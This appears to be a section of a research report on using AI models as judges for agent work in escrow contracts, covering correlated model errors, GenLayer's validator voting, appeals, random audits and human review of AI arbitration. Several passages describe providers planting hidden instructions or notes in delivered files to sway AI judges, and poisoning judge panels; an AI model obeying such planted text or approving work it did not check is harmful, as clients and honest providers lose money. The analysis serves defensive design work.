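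An operator needs to measure how often most of the panel misjudges the same case, as well as how often pairs of judges do. To limit false acceptances, the operator has to measure this using only work that should be rejected.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

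Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate. A provider whose agent runs on the same model as the judge may therefore have an advantage, especially if the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of looking up the prices.

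Later studies measured whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. By the formula above, the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

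Correct answers are less debatable in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have answered those problems correctly. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, both studies found rates close to the 5% assumed in the example.

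The most capable models also make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers on a general test (RewardBench) and a safety test (PKU-SafeRLHF).

| Panel | Judges | Effective size on RewardBench | Majority right on RewardBench | Majority right on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
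| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, but their errors on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.56. They averaged 92% accuracy there, so voting added about one point. On the safety test they averaged 71%, and voting lowered accuracy to 68%.

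Errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the largest effective size. But the small models made many more errors, and the mixed panel did worse on RewardBench than the three leading models alone.

### Whether a panel beats a single judge

In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In a second test, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap on legal questions, where a 15-model majority scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

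But an operator may not know in advance which judge is best. Qwen3-32B came first in Kohli's main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second. Judges in the main test averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel protected against choosing a poor judge.

Sun and colleagues formed every possible majority-vote panel of three, five or seven from eight small models and applied each to the 120 rated answers described earlier. Single judges accepted between 19 and 67 of the 72 bad answers, while panels of seven accepted between 42 and 50. Larger panels avoided both the worst and the best results, and the median number accepted stayed at 44 or 45. Five of the eight models accepted more than half of the bad answers, so they did not meet the condition that *e* is below one half.

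Requiring unanimity did not guarantee a real second opinion. Qwen3.5 9B alone accepted 19 bad answers, and requiring approval from Gemma 4 E4B as well reduced that only to 17. In the other two cases, Gemma gave no usable verdict, so it never voted against a bad answer that Qwen had accepted. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, reduced the 17 to 13 when all three had to approve, but left more good answers unpaid. When only a majority had to approve, adding Ministral raised the 17 to 34.

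The question the judges are asked also matters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for voting across models on reasoning problems, explains that voting works well when correct answers match and wrong answers differ from each other. If judges can only answer "accept" or "reject", all the mistaken judges give the same wrong answer. An escrow could instead ask each judge to look up the price of a particular yoghurt. Mistaken judges would then seldom report the same wrong price, unless they had read the same wrong page.

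### How GenLayer reaches a verdict

GenLayer is a blockchain in which each validator, a computer that approves transactions, runs a language model. The company's May 2025 post *Optimistic Democracy* describes how the validators vote.

If the grocery escrow used GenLayer, the network would first pick five validators with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that anyone can check. One of the five, the leader, reads the table, asks its model for a verdict and shares the result along with its inputs. The other four repeat the work with their own models and compare their results with the leader's. If a majority find the results equivalent, the network provisionally accepts the leader's verdict. If not, it appoints a new leader and starts again.

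Two models rarely produce identical text, so the contract's developer decides what counts as equivalent. In GenLayer's storm insurance example, two results are equivalent if both confirm a hurricane, with its category and location "roughly matching". That rule would be dangerous for a policy that paid only for category 3 and above, because a leader's report of category 3 might pass even though the other judges had found category 2. For the grocery job, the rule should at least require the same verdict. Developers can also turn the comparison off and trust the leader, which saves fees but leaves only one judge.

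According to GenLayer's documentation, anyone can appeal a verdict within a set period by posting a bond. More validators then join and vote on whether to overturn the verdict. If they vote to overturn it, the panel roughly doubles, a new leader proposes a result, and all the validators, old and new, vote on it. Further appeals can enlarge the panel until it includes every validator on the network. Appellants earn a reward if they turn out to be right and lose the bond if not.

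The company says a decision takes less than an hour and typically costs under a dollar. It published these figures before announcing its Bradbury test network in January 2026, so they are weak evidence of what a working court would cost.

### Whether the panel outvotes a fooled validator

GenLayer's 2024 post *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* argues that fooling three models out of five is harder than fooling one. This follows from the jury theorem, which generalizes the arithmetic above and, as GenLayer acknowledges, requires independent judges. The post reports no tests of whether the claim holds under attack.

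Whether the claim holds depends on which models the validators use. Suppose a planted text always fools one popular model and never fools any other. The table shows the chance that most validators run that model.

| Share of validators running the vulnerable model | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 after an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

If most validators use the vulnerable model, an appeal makes a wrong verdict more likely. Random selection stops the attacker from choosing the panel, but an attacker who knows that 60% of the network runs one model can target that model and will probably still sway a majority of the panel.

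GenLayer's documentation says each validator connects to a different model, but does not explain how the network enforces this. *Optimistic Democracy* says only that some validators use GPT and others might use Llama or Claude. An operator could run several validators on the cheapest model and report a different model name for each. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, as described earlier, could confirm which openly available model a validator ran. If a company hosts the model, the company would need to sign each answer.

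Even accurate model names would not be enough to show that validators make independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A network could learn more by giving validators tables of known quality and recording which validators misjudge the same tables. Validators must not be able to recognise these tables, or an operator could use a better or different model for the test.

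GenLayer also recommends that each validator rewrite incoming text differently before its model reads it. This may disrupt a planted instruction that depends on exact wording, but any accurate paraphrase would still include an invented price.

### AI verdicts on disputed Polymarket bets

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested AI judges on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that UMA had settled. Five models searched the web and applied Polymarket's rules. Each model ran three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

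| Model | Verdict matched UMA's | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. Since this was just an instruction in the prompt, a model may still have read about the result, which would inflate its score.

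Running the same model several times does not provide independent opinions. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer three times on 223 bets but matched UMA on only 185, so on at least 38 bets it repeated an answer that differed from UMA's. The runs may also find the same web pages, so voting among them removes random variation but not a consistent misreading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 answers per question from various models and found that a model's agreement with itself was only a weak sign that it was right. This sign was least reliable for the most consistent of the leading models.

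A majority vote across the models might do better, but Wen and colleagues do not report how often the models missed the same bets. DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude disagreed with UMA on 27, 28 and 31 bets. If those misses were independent, a majority of the three would miss about nine. With the worst possible overlap, it would miss 43, more than any model alone. Nine is probably too optimistic, because in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77.

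UMA's rulings may also be wrong, so matching them doesn't make a judge right. Bettors fiercely contested some of them, including the one on Zelensky's suit. Suppose UMA was wrong on 26 of the 259 bets. DeepSeek, which matched it on 232, could then have been right on as few as 206 if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, or as many as 258 if it avoided them all.

Using a panel only for jobs likely to end in a dispute would save money, but the models were poor at predicting disputes. The best model, given only the bets' rules and dates, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

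### Ways to make judges differ

Choosing a panel's models from different families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by reading models' internal activity as they judged true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. That share depended about as much on how often each model erred as on whether their errors coincided.

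Giving the same model different instructions appears to help even less. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition, assigning different reasoning strategies to different runs did not fix their shared mistakes.

These studies all measured ordinary errors, not attacks. Hossain and colleagues came closest by injecting shared failures and poisoning some of their data. When the failures affected only a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. An operator who monitors only correlation could therefore miss such an attack.

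Mixing strong and weak models could also make an attack easier. Five of the 11 judges in the mixed panel were small open models. In Subramanian's tests of single judges, a planted note reversed 77% of a small open model's correct verdicts. If a provider can sway all five small judges, it needs only one more vote for a majority.

Judges can also share errors because they see the same evidence, and giving each judge separate evidence addresses that cause. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for limits on debt. In 220 cases all four found nothing, but other models that read the complete filings found a limit in 16 of them. In none of the 16 had the four systems simply overlooked a clause they were shown, so a fifth judge with the same extract might not have helped.

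For the grocery table, each of five judges could check its own random sample of 30 prices. The panel should then combine its findings instead of voting. If 1% of the prices are invented, each judge has a 26% chance of finding one. The chance that at least three judges do is only 11%, so a majority vote would detect the problem less often than a single judge. But the chance that at least one judge finds an invented price is 78%. Before the panel rejects the table, the other judges can check the price in question, which protects an honest provider from one judge's mistake. Separate samples do not protect against a corrupted source if all five judges look up their prices on the same site.

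One judge could be assigned to look for such problems instead of voting. It would have to find the best reason to reject the table and support it with evidence the others can check, such as a shop page that shows a different price. This critic could expose an error the others missed, but it may share their blind spot or invent objections to honest work. Kohli, Chen, and Hossain and colleagues tested panels of voters, so their results do not show how well a critic would resist a provider's attempts to mislead it.

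Of these approaches, only a non-AI check has direct evidence that it works against deliberate manipulation. In Sun and colleagues' document tasks, recomputing the hash stopped every altered job that an evaluator's approval alone had let through. The grocery escrow could use programs to count rows and compare sampled prices, and use the panel only for questions such as whether a 450-gram jar and a 500-gram jar are the same product.

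## Adding appeals and human review to AI verdicts

ERC-8183 makes the first verdict final, so anyone who wants to allow appeals against an AI judge has to build them outside the standard. An appeal helps much more when it changes the kind of judge, the evidence or the interests involved than when it only adds judges of the same kind to review the same evidence.

### What an appeal has to change

Suppose an AI judge accepted the grocery table even though the provider invented 10% of the prices. Running the same judge again will probably give the same answer, as it did for about nine in ten of Li's software patches. GenLayer's larger appeal panels reduce the effect of random mistakes, but their judges still share whatever weakness the provider exploited with its evidence.

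A stronger model helps more, since Li's best judge accepted far fewer failed patches than the other two judges. New evidence helps most. For example, if the first judge read only the table and the second looks up 30 randomly chosen prices, the second has a 96% chance of finding at least one invented price.

When an operator has sold the verdict, the appeal has to go to someone with different interests, such as a juror or arbitrator with no connection to the job. But changing the judge can make the conflict of interest worse, as when UMA token holders vote on disputes they have bet on.

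Whoever hears the appeal needs the delivered file, the agreed test, a record of what the first judge read, and proof of who signed the verdict. Sun and colleagues rated 12 systems on whether others can verify such evidence later. Eight had restricted support for this, four had no support, and none had full support.

The cost of an appeal varies widely. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set a price of $2,500 per claim for a process where an AI model drafts the decision and a named human arbitrator signs it. The table compares this with cheaper options for the grocery job.

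| Appeal route | What changes | Cost | Time | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same file | Only random variation | Cents | Minutes | Repeats its own mistakes |
| Stronger model that looks up 30 prices | Judge and evidence | A few dollars at most | Minutes to hours | The price source may be wrong or corrupted |
| Three staked jurors | Judge and interests | $90 at the fee used earlier | Days or longer | Jurors earn money by matching the final ruling |
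| Named human arbitrator | Judge, interests and accountability | $2,500 | A month or more | May rely on the AI's draft |

For most agent jobs, the second route is the best first appeal. Paying for jurors or an arbitrator is worthwhile mainly when the sum is large, or when the dispute is about what the agreement means and a lookup can't settle it.

### When appealing pays

Let *V* be the amount a successful appeal would recover, *F* the fee the loser pays, and *p* the appellant's chance of winning. Appealing makes money on average if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *V*). With a $5 job and a $20 fee, a party should appeal only if it is more than 80% sure of winning.

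| Amount in dispute | Fee paid by the loser | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | 80% |
| $100 | $20 | 17% |
| $1,000 | $90 | 8% |
| $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% |
| $25,000 | $2,500 | 9% |

A provider may also want to protect its reputation. If a rejection cost it $15 in future business as well as the $5, it would have $20 to recover, and the threshold would fall to 50%. If appellants had to pay the $20 fee even when they won, an appeal would not make money whether the provider had $5 or $20 to recover.

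A dishonest client can take advantage of high thresholds. If it controls the evaluator, it can reject a thousand $5 jobs and expect few appeals, since each provider would be risking $20 to recover $5. One remedy is to let providers combine disputes that raise the same question. A hundred combined disputes would put $500 at stake for a single $20 fee, so the providers would need only a 4% chance of winning to break even. But more money would then depend on one ruling, which increases the incentive to corrupt it.

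### Random audits for small jobs

An audit does not depend on complaints, so it can find false acceptances the client never noticed. Suppose an evaluator gains $5 from each false verdict, and an auditor checks 2% of verdicts and recognises every false one among them. The evaluator then has a 2% chance of losing its bond each time it cheats. To deter it, the bond must be at least $250 ($5 divided by 0.02). If the auditor recognised only half of the false verdicts it checked, the bond would have to be at least $500.

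Checking more verdicts allows a smaller bond but costs more. The table assumes that each audit costs $20.

| Share of verdicts audited | Smallest bond that deters a $5 gain | Audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $0.20 |
| 2% | $250 | $0.40 |
| 10% | $50 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $10 | $10.00 |

Each verdict needs its own bond, so an evaluator with 1,000 verdicts open to audit would have to lock up $250,000 at the 2% rate. A single $250 bond could cover them all if audits happened immediately and the first failure ended the evaluator's business. A cheating evaluator would then issue 50 false verdicts on average by the time an audit caught one, for a total gain of $250, the same as the bond. If audits are slow, a single bond may be too small. An evaluator that could issue 100 false verdicts before the first audit would gain $500 and expect to lose only about $217, because the chance of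 at least one detection is 87%.

Honest evaluators would also lose money on their mistakes. An evaluator that gets 2% of verdicts wrong would lose an average of 10 cents per job under the 2% audit, twice the 5 cents it would earn from a 1% fee on a $5 job. Evaluation fees for small jobs would therefore have to rise.

An audit, like an appeal, needs different evidence from what the first judge used, and for the same reason. The sample should include both rejections and acceptances, and cases should be chosen after the evaluator has signed its verdict. Audits help few individual victims, since 98% of wrong verdicts go unexamined. Forfeited bonds could compensate the victims that audits do find.

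### The procedure in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published in February 2026 by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a complete dispute procedure for work that is hard to check. The provider puts a stake into escrow before starting. The contract assumes the delivered work is good unless the client challenges it within a set dispute period by posting a matching bond. If an automatic check cannot settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or confiscates the money accordingly. If someone discovers an error later, even after the dispute period, the provider's reputation score changes but no money moves.

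Under this procedure, the provider gets paid if no one responds, whereas under ERC-8183 the client gets a refund. An honest provider therefore no longer loses its pay because an evaluator failed to respond, but the client now has to find bad work in time.

Tomašev and colleagues do not say how large the stake should be or who receives it when the provider loses. Suppose the winner of a dispute takes the loser's stake or bond. If the provider stakes $200 on the $1,000 job, the client gains $1,200 by winning and loses $200 by losing, so a challenge is worthwhile with about a 14% chance of winning. If the provider stakes $5,000, the client needs about a 45% chance and must have $5,000 in cash to post as a bond. An oversized stake can therefore deter a client with a reasonable case, so the escrow should cap how much of the stake a challenger must match. The panel also needs to be paid. If its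 fee used up the loser's entire $20 on a $5 job, the client would again need to be 80% sure of winning.

The procedure is a proposal, and the paper reports no implementation or test of it. Some of its parts already operate separately, such as bonded claims and dispute windows in UMA and staked panels in Kleros. The corrections to reputation are the weakest part for now, because a provider that can create a new identity for pennies can abandon the one with the bad score. The panel can also consist of either humans or AI agents, so it is unclear whether its members would make the same mistakes as the first judge.

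Tomašev and colleagues recognise that strong checks could become a "luxury good", and that people with little money would then have to rely on unverified work. They recommend a minimum level of reliability for all users and compulsory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions. Random audits could provide part of that minimum for jobs too small to justify an appeal.

### Windows nobody watches

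A challenge window, the period in which someone can dispute a verdict before it becomes final, protects only clients who check the work. Suppose invented tables cost nothing to make, each pays $1,000 if unchallenged, and the client always wins a challenge. To make cheating unprofitable, the client would have to check more than 83% of deliveries with a $200 stake, or more than half with a $1,000 stake. For the grocery job, checking every table is simpler, since looking up 30 prices costs about $1.20.

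Subcontracting makes the timing harder. Suppose the provider hires another agent to cover ten of the 50 shops. Tomašev and colleagues would hold the provider responsible to the client for all the work and let it recover any loss from the subcontractor. If the window for challenging the subcontractor's work closes on Monday and the client finds the invented prices on Tuesday, the provider has to refund the client but can no longer challenge the subcontractor. The subcontractor's window should therefore close after the client's.

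### Appeals filed to delay payment

A party that expects to lose may appeal anyway to delay payment. At 10% annual interest, a 30-day delay on $1,000 costs the provider only about $8. But a small provider that needs cash may accept $800 today instead of waiting for the full amount, so a client can profit from a hopeless appeal. Making the loser pay the fee and compensate the winner for the delay would discourage this, as would limiting the number of appeals.

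Under ERC-8183, the client gets a refund if time runs out, so delay alone can decide a dispute in the client's favor. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, an operator's account of an agent job market, reports that short deadlines left providers too little time for good work, while long ones locked up clients' money with nothing happening. Default deadlines based on task complexity helped. Appeals make deadlines harder to set because they need time after delivery.

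### The race at expiry

CertiK found that after a job's deadline passes, the evaluator can still accept the work, but the client can also claim a refund. The code gives neither action priority, so the outcome depends on which transaction is recorded on the blockchain first.

The draft standard still had the race condition in late November 2026. Crapis and colleagues require the completion function to check the job's state and the caller's identity, but not the deadline.

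The client has the advantage in this race. It stands to recover $1,000, so it could pay a large transaction fee to go first, while the evaluator would earn only about $10 from a 1% fee. The provider has the most to lose but cannot call the completion function, so it should not rely on a late acceptance.

A hold would remove the race. If someone filed a bonded dispute before the deadline, the contract would block both completion and refund until the ruling. The hold would need its own time limit so that a dispute could not freeze the money forever. If the limit passed without a ruling, the original verdict could take effect. If the evaluator had never given a verdict, the provider should be able to take the case directly to the appeal body.

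A hook cannot provide this hold because it cannot stop the refund. If a hook blocked payment during a dispute, the client would get its money back at the deadline.

Appeals can be added without changing the standard, because the draft lets the evaluator be a smart contract. That contract could record the AI judge's verdict, wait for a challenge, collect any appeal ruling and only then send the final decision to the escrow. The job's deadline would have to leave time for these steps. For example, if the work takes seven days, the verdict one, the challenge window two and an appeal six, the deadline must be at least 16 days after the start.

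The evaluator contract would also have to enforce the seven-day delivery limit. Otherwise the provider could deliver on day 15 and leave no time for an appeal. The draft allows the evaluator to reject a job before delivery, so the contract could refund the client on day seven if the provider had delivered nothing.

### The AI arbitrator

In conventional arbitration, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator already combines an AI decision with human review. It launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*. By December 2026, the association's *AI Arbitrator* page also listed commercial cases, with the same limits.

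Both sides submit arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. The parties can correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues for the human arbitrator to review, and drafts an award. Under the February 2026 rules, the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, but the association will replace the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

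There is little evidence of results from the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association claims on its page that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, but does not give the number of awards. Most of these figures predate any award. In October 2025, the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed the same time saving, and a cost saving of at least 35%, to "early testing".

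The association also told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*) that the tool could cut cases from 60–75 days to 30–45. That is a saving of about 44% at the midpoints, much larger than the one on the association's own page. Parties may have to file before the deadlines to achieve this, because even without a counterclaim or extensions, the rules allow 30 business days, or about six weeks, for the three main submissions. The feedback stage and the award come after that.

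The restriction to documents suits many agent disputes, where the evidence is files, logs and web pages, but it excludes cases about the credibility of witnesses (Mayer Brown, 2025). The claimant must also supply names, postal addresses and phone numbers for both parties, so a client cannot use the process against a provider it knows only as a wallet address. Courts can enforce an award against a party they can reach, but KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that nobody yet knows how courts will treat awards produced with this much help from AI.

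Disputes could also go to a conventional arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a specialist panel in July. Its arbitrators may understand an escrow contract better than a generalist would, but their ruling would not move the escrowed money by itself. Either the job would have to name an evaluator contract that acts on the arbitrator's signature, or the losing party would have to pay separately.

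### What a human reviewer can miss

A human signature does not prove that a human checked the reasoning. In August 2025, a sole arbitrator in Montreal dismissed a clinic's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars against a public health institution. AI had invented every legal citation in the award. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, so they had to start again more than eight months after the award.

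The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to AI. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court rejected a separate challenge based on the law, holding that an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment. A court may therefore leave a wrong award in place if the arbitrator followed the right procedure. The invented citations made this case unusually easy to prove. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes.

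Parties using the AI Arbitrator can correct its summaries of their cases, a safeguard that the Montreal case apparently lacked. But they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot point out a mistake in either until the decision is final.

Suppose the reviewer of the grocery job sees only a summary saying that the table has 10,000 rows, that 30 sampled prices matched and that the judge recommends payment. The reviewer could notice that the agreement required 50 sampled prices, or that the judge had ignored the rule on loyalty cards. But even a careful reviewer could not tell that the judge had opened the wrong file, never visited the shops or followed an instruction hidden in the table, because the summary contains no evidence of those errors.

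Reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and that frequent requests for approval make this worse. They recommend letting routine work pass and requiring a written justification or a manual check when the case is uncertain or the stakes are high. They add that a reviewer without real control may be there only to take the blame.

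Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to see how often reviewers overturn AI verdicts. That rate would be useful, but a low one could mean either that the AI is usually right or that the reviewers approve everything. An operator can tell which by mixing in verdicts it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers should also see the original file and look up some prices themselves, preferably before they learn the AI's verdict. At one minute per price and $40 an hour, checking 30 prices costs $20. That is reasonable for a $1,000 table, but for $5 jobs an operator could afford it only for a small random sample.
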